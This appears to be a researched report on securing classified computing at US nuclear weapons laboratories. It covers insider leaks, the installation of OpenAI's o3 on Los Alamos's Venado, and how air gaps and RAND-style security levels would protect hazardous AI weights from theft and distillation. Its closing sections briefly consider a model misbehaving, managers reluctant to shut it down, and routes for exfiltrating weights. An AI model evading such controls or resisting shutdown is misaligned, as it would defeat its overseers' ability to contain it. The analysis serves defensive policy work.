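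People with an account on a machine can open only the files they have permission to read. Each file has an owner, usually the person who created it, and is assigned to a group of users. The owner can set separate permissions for the group and for everyone else to read the file, change it or run it as a program. To make access simpler to manage, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lets a project define a role with named approvers and conditions such as a Q clearance. When an approver adds someone to the role, that person automatically gets access to the project's machines and groups.

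The "everyone else" setting is dangerous because one careless command could open a file to all users of the machine. Livermore Computing (2020) therefore restricts many shared directories to the owner and group, and home directories to the owner alone. It monitors these settings on both the classified and open sides and resets any that are too permissive. An exemption for a shared directory requires written approval from an associate director, one of the laboratory's senior managers. Livermore Computing's *EZFILES*, an older manual, dates the automatic monitoring to April 1999.

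This system has some weak points. Approvers have to review the members of each role every year, but according to Livermore Computing's *IDM Unix Group Revalidation*, an approver who does not recognise a name can choose "Nothing", and the person stays in the role until somebody finds out more. An owner can also pass files on. In the system that the older manual describes, one command gave another user a copy, and that user then owned it and controlled who else could read it. A system administrator with full privileges can also change the permissions on any file.

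*Purple Computational Environment* (Barney and Shuler, 2006) describes a classified Livermore machine on which some commonly used file systems limited each user to 16 groups. Someone who worked on many projects might have needed more.

With permissions of this kind, a site could let many people query an AI model through a program while allowing only a few administrators to read the file that holds its weights. But the site could not use file permissions to give a chemist the model's knowledge of chemistry and withhold its knowledge of virology, because both are stored in the same weights.

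When someone breaks the rules, the laboratory has to record it. Under the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an "infraction" is a procedural mistake that exposed no secrets, and a "violation" is a case where secrets got out or may have. The companies and universities that run the laboratories can face civil penalties for violations. These measures do not stop people from misusing access they properly hold, and some insiders have done so.

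### One scientist, three requests

Suppose a materials scientist at Livermore has a Q clearance and studies how plutonium ages. The metal decays slowly, which damages its structure and leaves helium inside, and she wants to know whether this would affect a particular warhead. She asks for a weapons code, the input files that describe the warhead, and the results of a Los Alamos team that has studied ageing in a different warhead. The rules determine who decides whether she gets them but do not settle the decision in advance, though the likely answers are fairly clear.

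She would probably get access to the code. Her part of the laboratory approves her classified account, and an approver for the code's group adds her to that group. The developers may let the group run the program without seeing its source code. That should be enough for her, because she wants to change the plutonium's properties, which the program reads from a separate file.

The input files are more sensitive, because a full set describes the shape and materials of a real warhead and is close to a blueprint. The team that works on the warhead owns the files and decides how much of them she needs for her question. It might give her the part that describes the plutonium core, or a simplified model of the whole warhead. It would refuse her the files for other warheads unless she showed that comparing them was part of her assigned work.

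The Los Alamos results are on another laboratory's machine, in directories she cannot open. Before the team sends her anything, it has to verify her clearance and her need to know. It would probably send its measurements of aged plutonium, which are directly relevant to her work, and withhold its simulations of the complete warhead. If some of the files also described the devices that prevent unauthorised use, they would fall under Sigma 15. She would then need her site coordinator's approval, and would probably not get it, because those devices have nothing to do with plutonium.

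If the team refuses, her Q clearance does not entitle her to anything more. Her manager could argue her case, but would find it hard to explain why she needs results that neither of them has seen.

### What compartments protect, and what they cost

Compartments limit how much one insider can take, as the old Sigma categories were meant to do. Sigma 1 covered the theory and complete design of thermonuclear weapons, Sigma 3 covered manufacturing information that did not fully reveal how a weapon worked, and Sigma 5 covered production rates and the size of the stockpile. A factory spy with access only to Sigma 3 could have stolen the method for making a part, but not the design of the bomb.

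This is evidence of what the department intended. It is harder to establish how much theft the compartments have prevented, because prevented thefts leave no record. The argument for compartments rests mostly on the common-sense point that people cannot copy files they cannot open.

Need to know may keep people who could help each other from sharing their findings. In the plutonium example, Livermore and Los Alamos might each find a small oddity in a different warhead and dismiss it, even though the two results together would have pointed to a common cause.

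The best-known evidence that need to know can slow work comes from wartime Los Alamos. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the young soldiers who ran the calculating machines there did not know what the numbers were for, and had solved three problems in nine months. After the laboratory got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the soldiers also found better ways to organise the work. But part of the improvement came from people who could suggest such changes once they understood the purpose. The case was also extreme, since the users of today's codes know that they are simulating weapons.

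The Department of Energy has abolished eleven compartments in fifteen years, apparently because it concluded that it had too many. Its new security order, also from August 2026, aims to remove "unnecessary burdens, delays, and expenses" and lets each site write more of its own rules, subject to federal approval. The order covers security in general, so it is only indirect evidence about compartments. The department still requires every user to have a need to know for the specific information. With fewer compartments, more decisions about access fall to the people who own the files, who know the work best but may find it awkward to refuse a colleague.

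## How often has secret data escaped?

The best-known security failures at the weapons laboratories involved people who already had a clearance and a reason to be in the building. Los Alamos had four such scares between 1999 and 2006. One was a false alarm, and in another the missing items turned up behind a photocopier. Together, the four scares led the Department of Energy (DOE) to change how it lets people store secret data.

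### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

In 1993 and 1994, Wen Ho Lee, who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, copied a large set of them onto portable tapes, along with input files that described real warheads. Nobody acted on it for about five years.

At the time, Los Alamos kept classified and unclassified files in separate parts of one computing system. A user needed a clearance and a password to reach the classified part, but could then relabel a file as unclassified and move it to the other part. According to the indictment, Lee did this and then copied the files from the unclassified part onto nine tapes. In 1997 he made a tenth tape directly from the classified part. Together the tapes held about 800 megabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick today.

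The FBI found the copying by chance. It had been investigating Lee for years because it suspected that China had obtained design data on the W88, a submarine missile warhead. After the laboratory fired him in March 1999, investigators searched his computer and found traces of the transfers. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, none of which accused him of giving the data to anyone.

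Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement, while the case against him weakened. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony at a bail hearing. A senior Los Alamos manager had testified that the tapes could change the global strategic balance in the wrong hands, but a retired weapons designer said that nearly all the physics in them was public. Most of the files had carried only a provisional label for unreviewed computer output, and officials formally classified them after the investigation began.

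In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge, James Parker, sentenced him to time served and apologised for how the government had held him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him to the press.

Seven of the tapes are still missing. Lee said he had made them as backups and thrown them away, but FBI agents who dug through the county landfill did not find them. No public evidence shows that anyone else read them. However, copies of the files had also sat for years on the lab's open network, where an intruder would have needed little more than a password to reach them. The loss could therefore range from nothing to a working set of weapons codes.

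In April 1999 the department shut down classified computing at all three weapons laboratories for about two weeks and began to tighten the rules for moving files to unclassified machines. Livermore now requires two reviewers for outgoing files, which would have made Lee's first method much harder. Congress then created the NNSA to run the weapons programme and allowed the department to fine contractors for mishandling classified information. Many of the later cases are public only because of those fines.

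### Two hard drives and a wildfire

In May 2000, while Lee was in jail, a wildfire approached Los Alamos. Staff went to a vault to secure two portable hard drives and found them gone. The drives held technical details of American and foreign weapons and belonged to a team that would travel to find and disarm a terrorist's nuclear bomb.

Only people with the right clearance could enter the locked vault, but more than two dozen of them could do so without an escort. Nobody had to sign for what they took out, because the government had stopped requiring logs in the early 1990s for individual secret items. The laboratory waited about three weeks before it told the department that the drives were missing.

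The missing hard drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, and prosecutors charged no one. Somebody may have mislaid the drives and been too frightened to admit it, but the government never publicly established who put them behind the photocopier. Their return does not prove that the data stayed secret, since a person can copy a hard drive without leaving a trace.

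The department tightened access to vaults and resumed tracking each piece of portable media. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed the affair for the department, warned that the Lee case and the search for the drives had badly damaged morale. Fear of punishment can also weaken security by making people slow to report a loss.

### The disks that never existed

The new tracking system caused the next crisis in July 2004, when an inventory at Los Alamos counted two fewer computer disks than expected. A student had also just injured an eye in a laser accident, and the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work. Some activities restarted within weeks, but the riskiest did not resume until the following year.

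Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks that nobody made. No secrets escaped, but the laboratory needed months to establish that the cause was a clerical error and not theft.

Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost about $121 million, while the NNSA estimated about $370 million. GAO examined the cost in 2005 but could not confirm either figure because the laboratory had not recorded shutdown costs separately. Some of the money paid for safety reviews that may have been worthwhile, but the false alarm probably still cost far more than all the fines the department has imposed for real security violations.

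### Files in a trailer

In October 2006 police answered a call at a trailer home in Los Alamos and found hundreds of pages of classified documents, some on paper and some on USB memory sticks. An archivist had taken them home from her job at one of the laboratory's contractors, where she had scanned old weapons documents into a computer. She said she took them to catch up on her work.

She had a clearance and worked in a secure room, where she could copy the files to a memory stick and carry it out in her pocket. The department's inspector general found that the classified computers there had open USB ports, although staff had known for years that such ports were a risk. Some security rules contradicted each other, and nobody had enforced others.

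Investigators reported no sign that she had passed the documents to anyone. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation. The head of the NNSA lost his job a few months later, partly because of this case. In 2007 the department proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California, which had run the laboratory until June 2006, and $300,000 for the company that replaced it.

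### Computers with nowhere to put a disk

The laboratories had spent years writing better rules for tapes, drives and disks, but the more lasting remedy was to have fewer of them. In May 2004, two months before the false alarm, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the department would move its classified desktop work to computers without removable storage within five years. After the 2006 case, Los Alamos also blocked the remaining ports on its classified machines.

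A diskless workstation has a screen, a keyboard and a small box that connects to a server in a locked room. The user's files stay on the server, and nothing on the desk holds data after the user logs out, so stealing the box yields no data. The laboratory therefore has far fewer storage devices to track. The user has nowhere to plug in a memory stick, and electronic files can leave only through the transfer service.

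This would have stopped Lee from making his tenth tape at his own desk and the archivist from filling her memory sticks, though she could still have taken paper home. It also concentrates the risk in the server's administrators, who can access everyone's files, and in the operators who write tapes for approved transfers and still handle removable media every day.

Changes to the hardware cannot erase what people remember. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1988, offered two decades later to help Venezuela build a nuclear weapon. He was dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official, and in 2015 a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

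### What inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the DOE Office of Enforcement (2025) wrote to the director of Livermore, the home of El Capitan, about repeated incidents over three years in which people had brought ordinary electronics into secure rooms. The devices included mobile phones, smart televisions with Bluetooth, and laptops with Wi-Fi, cameras and microphones. Such devices can photograph a screen or record a conversation, and their radios can send data out of the secure room.

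Carelessness was only part of the cause. Livermore divides its secure buildings into five types of space with different rules, so that employees can keep their phones where it is safe. But the signs and maps were often wrong about where people handled classified information. The laboratory had also dismissed one instructive incident as "isolated", and some of its planned corrections only recommended or requested a change. The Office of Enforcement imposed no penalty and did not report that any secrets had escaped. Livermore was already correcting its maps and considering electronic detectors.

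A more serious case involved the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, a smaller site that develops sensors and measuring equipment for the weapons programme. In March 2024 its operator discovered that people there had processed classified information on computers not approved for it. The operator closed its inquiry that August but did not report the matter to the department's counterintelligence office until February 2025, according to the DOE Office of Enforcement (2025) letter announcing a formal investigation.

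The NNSA proposed a penalty of $196,350 in October 2026, apparently as a result of that investigation. One of its findings carried the highest severity rating, which means actual harm to national security or a high potential for it. Hayden (2026) reported in *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* that officials have not said what the information was or whether anyone without permission saw it. The operator could still contest the findings.

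In July 2026 the department also opened an investigation at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026) describes the subject only as "improper protection of a classified desktop computer", which could mean anything from an unlocked door to a serious loss.

NNSA head Brandon Williams seems to think the problem goes beyond a few careless sites. In November 2025 he warned employees against spreading classified information and told them that past actions by people connected with the agency had "undermined national leadership's confidence" in its ability to protect such information, according to *NNSA head Williams ‘saddened’ by compromise of classified info, according to memo* (Salem, 2025).

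### Secrets on the wrong computer

The Santa Barbara case is an example of a problem that has troubled the department for decades. A person who knows a secret types it into an unclassified computer, perhaps without realising that it is secret. This puts the secret outside the classified system without anyone carrying a file across an air gap.

The longest known exposure was at Sandia. In 2012 a supervisor noticed that an employee's presentation contained classified information about weapon design. Investigators found 47 versions of it on unsecured servers, the earliest from 1997, and foreign citizens had been able to access them for years, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Up in Arms*. When Sandia tried to remove the presentation, staff searched only for files with the same title and missed copies under other names. The NNSA cited the laboratory's operator for four violations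 at the most serious level, with a fine of $577,500, the Associated Press (2015) reported.

Staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a science laboratory in Tennessee, processed presentations containing classified information on unapproved systems for about five years before anyone noticed in 2016. The laboratory's operator paid $120,000 to settle the case, according to *UT-Battelle has to take corrective action, pay $120,000 after unauthorized disclosure* (Huotari, 2017).

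These leaks were slower and quieter than Lee's copying, but they may have exposed secrets to more people, because an unclassified network has many users and is usually connected to the internet. They also show how much an air gap relies on people recognising secrets, which is hard even for weapon designs, despite the department's detailed classification guides.

### Attacks over the internet

Hackers have repeatedly broken into the department's unclassified systems. In December 2020 the department said that attackers who had tampered with SolarWinds software had entered its business networks but had not reached the NNSA's national security work. In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint to enter NNSA systems, and officials said they knew of no loss of classified information. In November 2026 someone hacked an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the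 Director of National Intelligence. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, classified systems were unaffected.

More attacks of this kind are likely because the unclassified systems have many known weaknesses. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2025 lists 123 recommendations from one review of unclassified cybersecurity across the department. It also describes a contractor's employee who emailed export-controlled technical data to his personal account when he left his job. He would have needed another method on a closed network with no connection to outside email.

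By contrast, there is no publicly known, confirmed case of an outsider reaching the classified weapons computers over the internet. This is the best evidence that the air gap works, although it comes largely from officials with an interest in saying so, and it covers only attacks over the internet. In 2008 a malicious program spread through the Pentagon's classified networks. William Lynn wrote in 2010, when he was deputy secretary of defence, that it had arrived on a memory stick plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East. Removable media such as memory sticks can carry malicious programs into closed networks as well as data out of them.

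Most of the known losses of classified data in this field therefore began with someone who had legitimate access. Few of those people seem to have meant harm. An exception was a former employee of Bechtel Jacobs, a contractor at Oak Ridge, who removed classified items and tried to sell them, according to ElectricNet's *Department Of Energy Cites Bechtel Jacobs For Classified Information Security* (2010). The record contains many more cases of carelessness, perhaps because careless people do less to hide what they did.

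### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Nobody can tell from the record how often a classified computing site loses data, because the record contains only the losses that somebody noticed, and a successful thief would try to go undetected.

Luck played a large part in exposing the known cases. Investigators found Lee's copying while pursuing a different suspicion, a wildfire sent staff to the vault in 2000, and the police who found the archivist's files were not looking for secrets. Without these events, the losses might have stayed hidden for longer or for good. Some losses did stay hidden for years, about five for Lee's first tapes and for Oak Ridge's presentations, and up to fifteen for Sandia's.

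The W88 affair is a rare case in which the government learned of a loss but not how it happened. It learned of the theft only because a Chinese source gave the CIA a document in 1995 containing secret details of the warhead. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that China had obtained weapons information by espionage, but they could not determine how much. The government never publicly proved who had supplied the W88 data, or even which organisation it came from.

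Some losses that officials know about reach the public late or not at all. The NNSA first described a 2010 disclosure at its Nevada test site in September 2014, when it proposed a $110,000 fine (Jacobson, 2014, *NNSA Proposes $110,000 Fine for Security Incident at Nevada National Security Site*). The inspector general published only a short summary of *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), an audit finished in May 2026, because the full text contained sensitive information. This is reasonable, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means outsiders can count only fines and summaries.

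A count of incidents can also rise because security has improved, as when a laboratory installs detectors and finds more mobile phones, or fall because people have stopped looking. The DOE Office of Inspector General neither opened nor completed any investigation into public leaks of classified information between April and September 2025. This may mean that nothing leaked, that another office handled the cases, or that fewer people were looking, since the office had lost about 30 per cent of its staff before it restructured that year.

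## What happened when a commercial AI model was installed at Los Alamos?

In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory installed OpenAI's o3, a commercial AI model, on a supercomputer called Venado and ran it on a classified network. This is the closest publicly known case to the arrangement that Nevo and others propose, in which a company's model weights are kept in a government building and only cleared people can use them. But it is limited as a precedent for hosting hazardous models because the public could already use o3 through OpenAI's own service.

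### The agreement

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. It would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a later model from the same series on Venado, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories to share. These "reasoning" models work through a problem in steps before they answer. OpenAI and Los Alamos had already worked together to test how much advanced models might help someone make a biological weapon.

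OpenAI and Los Alamos described the deal differently. Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian, such as treating disease, protecting the power grid and studying high-energy physics. It mentioned nuclear weapons only near the end, when it described work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure weapons and materials. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) put national security first and said that Venado would move to a classified network, a detail OpenAI left out. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its work with the Trump administration.

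For the nuclear work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would review the uses or whether it could refuse one. The laboratory probably has more control than OpenAI, because a clearance does not entitle a researcher to see a weapons calculation, so Los Alamos can decide how much the company learns about what its model is doing. A company can search users' conversations for signs of misuse on its own servers, but on a closed network only the laboratory can do this.

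### Briefcases under armed guard

The laboratory opened Venado in April 2024, about a year before the model arrived. It had 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator, and 920 more without the accelerator. Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, puts its speed at about 10 quintillion calculations a second. That would make it faster than El Capitan, but Venado ranked 22nd in the world at the time, so the figure must refer to the less precise arithmetic that AI models use.

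In May 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox. The guards were mainly protecting OpenAI's property. The company had offered o3 to the public since April but had never released the weights, which a thief could have used without paying. The weights could also be carried out of the laboratory in a few briefcases, and most of the known losses at the weapons laboratories began with people who were allowed to be there.

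Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. On 15 May, Los Alamos National Laboratory described the move as under way in *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), where Mark Chadwick, an associate director, said it "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August and says the system served a wide range of scientific research before then.

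Both accounts could be roughly right. Livermore allowed about six months for El Capitan's move, so Los Alamos may likewise have started its move in the spring and opened the classified service to users in August. The date affects how much testing was possible. Scientists could have had about three months to try o3 on harmless problems before giving it classified information on Vox's account, but much less time on the laboratory's.

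### Who uses it, and for what

Scientists at the three laboratories type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said.

The laboratory's August announcement named two subjects for the classified machine, the aging of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, plan experiments and run its facilities better. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, described larger hopes to Vox. He suggested that AI could search the secret data for a high explosive that does not detonate when dropped, or for parts that are cheaper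 and safer to make.

These are plans and hopes, and the public evidence that o3 has been useful on the classified side is Grider's remark about demand. People can come to depend on a tool because it saves them time, even if it doesn't help them discover anything. A weapons scientist who did make a discovery with its help might not be able to publish it. Demand is also a problem for anyone who wants to house a hazardous model this way. If hundreds of scientists relied on such a model and it began to behave oddly, the managers who ought to switch it off would be under pressure to keep it running.

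A model on the classified network does not have access to all of the laboratory's secrets. Grider showed Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data that the laboratory considers too sensitive for an accessible network. Officials would not let Keating question the model himself.

The people he met did not regard the model as a danger either. Geoff Fairchild, Lang's deputy, said he had never talked with colleagues about how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, said outsiders "think we're building Skynet", the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films, and that nothing of the kind was happening. This attitude was reasonable for o3, which millions of people were using. It would be a weakness at a site for a hazardous model, where staff would have to guard against the model as well as against thieves and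 spies.

### What open science lost

Before the move, researchers used Venado for unclassified work on materials, disease and the power grid. One team trained a model to predict how materials break. Earlier scientific models of this kind mostly had fewer than a million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and researchers had to retrain them for each material. The team's largest model had 3 billion parameters and covered steel, tungsten, aluminium, shale and a type of high explosive.

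Some projects lost access to Venado when it went behind the air gap, according to Vox, which does not name them. The fracture team's work suggests that the move could have disrupted some kinds of work more than others. The team had run most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, a Los Alamos machine reserved for open science, and could presumably have continued there. But it had needed Venado to generate training data and to train the large model.

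Chadwick said that the laboratory had always meant to move Venado, so its open users should have known that their time was limited, but the laboratory had nothing equivalent to give them. Vox calls the interrupted projects "one big reason" for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. That reason fits Vision better than Mission, because Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) plans to use Mission only for classified work, as the replacement for its Crossroads machine, which it would have had to replace anyway. Vision is for unclassified research and is supposed to have similar AI capabilities. Open users would then have more than they do at Livermore, where the open twin is much smaller.

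The open users have had a long wait, and it has grown longer:

| When Los Alamos gave the date | What it expected |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | A new AI machine for basic science in 2026 |
| October 2025 | Vision and Mission both operating in 2027 |
| July 2026 | Full deployment of the two machines in 2027 and 2028 |

In April 2026, Vox expected both Mission and Vision to arrive that summer. However, the laboratory was due to receive only a single test server that summer, with Starlight, the first part of Mission, to follow later in the year, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). If Vision is the machine that arrives in 2028, open science will have gone about three years without a successor to Venado. Vision should be much better than Venado, since each of the new AI processors is designed to be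 over twelve times as fast at AI work as Venado's.

So the installation's largest known drawback affected people who had no part in it. A site for hazardous models could avoid this by buying a machine for the purpose, but a government in a hurry would be tempted to take one already in use, as Los Alamos did.

### A model that was soon out of date

When the laboratory announced in August 2025 that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest o3 reasoning model", o3 was no longer the company's best, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. By mid-2026 OpenAI was previewing GPT-5.6, at first only to users selected by the US government, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which, like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was among the strongest models available to the public.

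The most recent OpenAI model that Los Alamos has publicly named as running on Venado is still o3. The laboratory's August 2026 factsheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, lists Venado first among the laboratory's strengths but doesn't name any model that runs on it. The laboratory may have installed a newer model without announcing it. If not, its weapons scientists are using a model released about 19 months before GPT-6.2 Astra. In that time, the leading models have become able to finish many programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

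Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has explained how updates reach the machine. The only delivery anyone has described was by hand, and new models would presumably arrive the same way. The air gap cannot account for a delay this long, because a courier needs only a day or two. Approvals, testing, contracts and the capacity of a machine built in 2024 are more likely causes, and the laboratory could speed up at least some of these. The GPT-5.6 preview shows that government users can even get a model before the public does when OpenAI runs it on its own servers.

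### Other models on the classified side

Venado was not the first NNSA machine to offer a language model on a classified network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) had opened a model service called LLamaMe to users of its classified facility in April, a month before the briefcases arrived. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, claimed only that the Venado installation was the first time OpenAI's reasoning models had been used for national security on a government computer of this kind.

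LLamaMe runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At first the classified side had only Meta's Llama 3.3. By the spring of 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had expanded this to three Llama models, two OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b), and a smaller model that helps to search documents. A user's program can send 20 requests a minute by default, and the access key expires after 30 days. The questions and answers stay on the classified side.

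Unlike Los Alamos, Livermore offers its staff the latest commercial models only for unclassified data, through outside providers and with an allowance of $500 a year for each user (Westlund, 2026, *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*). Anthropic's Claude is also available at the laboratory. A Livermore scientist may therefore use a leading model for unclassified work, such as a conference paper, but an older, weaker one for classified work on a warhead. Los Alamos used guards and briefcases to bring a stronger model onto its classified side, though that model's advantage over free models has probably shrunk since then.

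Open-weight models are much easier to update, because nobody needs the developer's permission or has to keep the file secret during transfer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells users who want to run their own model to treat it like any other software they install. They must record its exact version and source, and check its country of origin, its licence and what is known about its training data. The Department of Energy bans all models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Livermore warns that even a permitted model may have been trained on the output of a banned one.

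Some file formats hold little besides the model's weights, but others, including a common PyTorch format, can carry hidden instructions that run when somebody opens the file. Users who do not understand what a file will do are supposed to stop and ask a security officer.

These rules sensibly address the risk that a download contains malicious code or breaks the law, but they do not require anyone to test what information the model can provide or how it behaves. That omission matters little for a programming assistant that anyone can download, but a site for hazardous models would need to run those tests first.

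The laboratories are also learning to train their own model. Sandia leads the ASC-funded pilot project, which draws on data that the three laboratories cannot easily share. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) gives the model's name as Chandler, after a city in Arizona. The project uses federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the same model on its own documents and sends the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages the three sets and returns the result for another round, and the documents never leave the laboratory that owns them.

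Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, describes a trial in which teams further trained Llama models on about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of published scientific papers, divided among the three laboratories. The models had originally been trained on text up to December 2023. The teams finished a version with 8 billion parameters in eight rounds, which took 28 hours, compared with 45 hours for training on all the papers in one place. They had not finished a version with 70 billion parameters. Livermore's share ran on a machine in its unclassified restricted zone. The teams have also begun to use the laboratories' own data.

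The NNSA eventually wants to do this with classified data. Si Hammond, a programme director quoted by Sandia Lab News, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on such data. Such a model would make need-to-know restrictions harder to enforce. Carlson says the aim is to share the model without sharing the data, but a model can repeat or reconstruct some of its training data. In the earlier example, the Los Alamos team could refuse to give the materials scientist its simulations of a warhead, but she might still get part of their contents by asking a model the team had helped to train.

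### From a guarded room to a secret cloud

Venado is a row of cabinets in one building, and its operators know exactly where o3's weights are. The NNSA's newer classified computing is more spread out. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), Livermore is the main data centre for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing service intended to help the weapons sites design parts together. In June 2026 the NNSA added the cloud for Secret Restricted Data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services.

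A cloud is a pool of computers that many users share over a network, which can be closed. This cloud is for product development, engineering, simulation and data analysis, as well as the Genesis Mission projects. The NNSA did not say in its announcement where the computers are, whether Amazon's employees operate them, or which AI models they will run.

A hazardous model would be safer on a machine like Venado than in a cloud. A guarded room protects weights partly because few people can enter it or administer the machine inside. In a cloud, administrators may be able to reach the weights from elsewhere on the network, and some of them may work for a contractor. The NNSA's investment in shared computing makes the cloud more convenient for a model like o3, though. The NNSA could install one copy for every site to use and replace it without taking over another laboratory's supercomputer.

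### Whom the isolation protects

The isolation at Los Alamos protects the laboratory's data. A scientist could not have described a warhead to the public version of ChatGPT, because the question would have gone over the internet to a company's servers. With o3 installed on the air-gapped classified network, both the question and the answer stay on that network.

Installing o3 at Los Alamos did nothing to protect the rest of the world from the model. Anyone with an account could query it through OpenAI's service, subject to the company's filters. OpenAI also kept its own copy of the weights, so the installation created one more place to steal them from. The Los Alamos copy was probably well guarded, but that did not make the copies on OpenAI's servers any safer.

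Holding a truly hazardous model would require the company to move or destroy every other copy and stop selling access. OpenAI did neither under the Venado agreement. The agreement is good evidence that a company will lend a government the weights of a product it continues to sell. It is much harder to say whether a company would surrender a model it could then never sell, since Los Alamos did not have to ask OpenAI to do that.

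The laboratory may eventually hold the only copy of a model. In its August 2026 factsheet, it says it wants to use its experimental results, including data from weapons tests, to build AI models as capable as the leading commercial ones. A model trained on those data could contain information about nuclear weapons that no public model does, and the air gap would then keep the model's answers secret as well as its users' questions.

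## Which dangers of an AI model would isolation stop?

A site for a hazardous model would have to keep the model away from the public, which the isolation at Los Alamos was never meant to do. An air gap would help a great deal against outside hackers and against a model that acts on other people's computers. It would help much less against insiders, and it would be pointless once somebody had published an equally dangerous model.

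### Theft by outsiders

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security work. The report sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources and sets out what it would take to stop each one. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government.

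Levels 1 and 2 are basic precautions and good industry practice. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, who can run more than a hundred a year. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

Level 5 is the first level to require full isolation. The weights must stay on a network with no outside connection, or in special hardware that can run the model but never release it. No more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave the isolated network each month in any form, and several people must approve each transfer. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to copy out. RAND advises setting such limits with wide margins, because part of a model or a compressed copy may also be dangerous.

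In 2024 RAND considered Level 5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought Level 3 precautions would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a great power's top-priority operation. The levels are therefore a reasonable checklist but not a measure of how safe a site is.

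Since then, an industry task force has begun to work out how to build Level 5 security. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The draft puts the company's research on an air-gapped network that can span several sites. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and approved programs may run. The link out of each enclave is physically too slow to carry the weights away. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put this design into operation within six months of deciding to.

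The task force doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Security Priorities*, arguing that Level 5 needs powers only a government has. Three of them work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies. The firm would gain from stricter standards, but that interest has little bearing on this argument because a private firm cannot sell government powers.

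An air gap would also stop nearly all distillation, a kind of theft that doesn't require taking the weights. A rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which it can't do if it can't reach the model. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation can also capture how a model reasons, as Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. But a company could get most of this protection without an air gap by keeping the model off the market.

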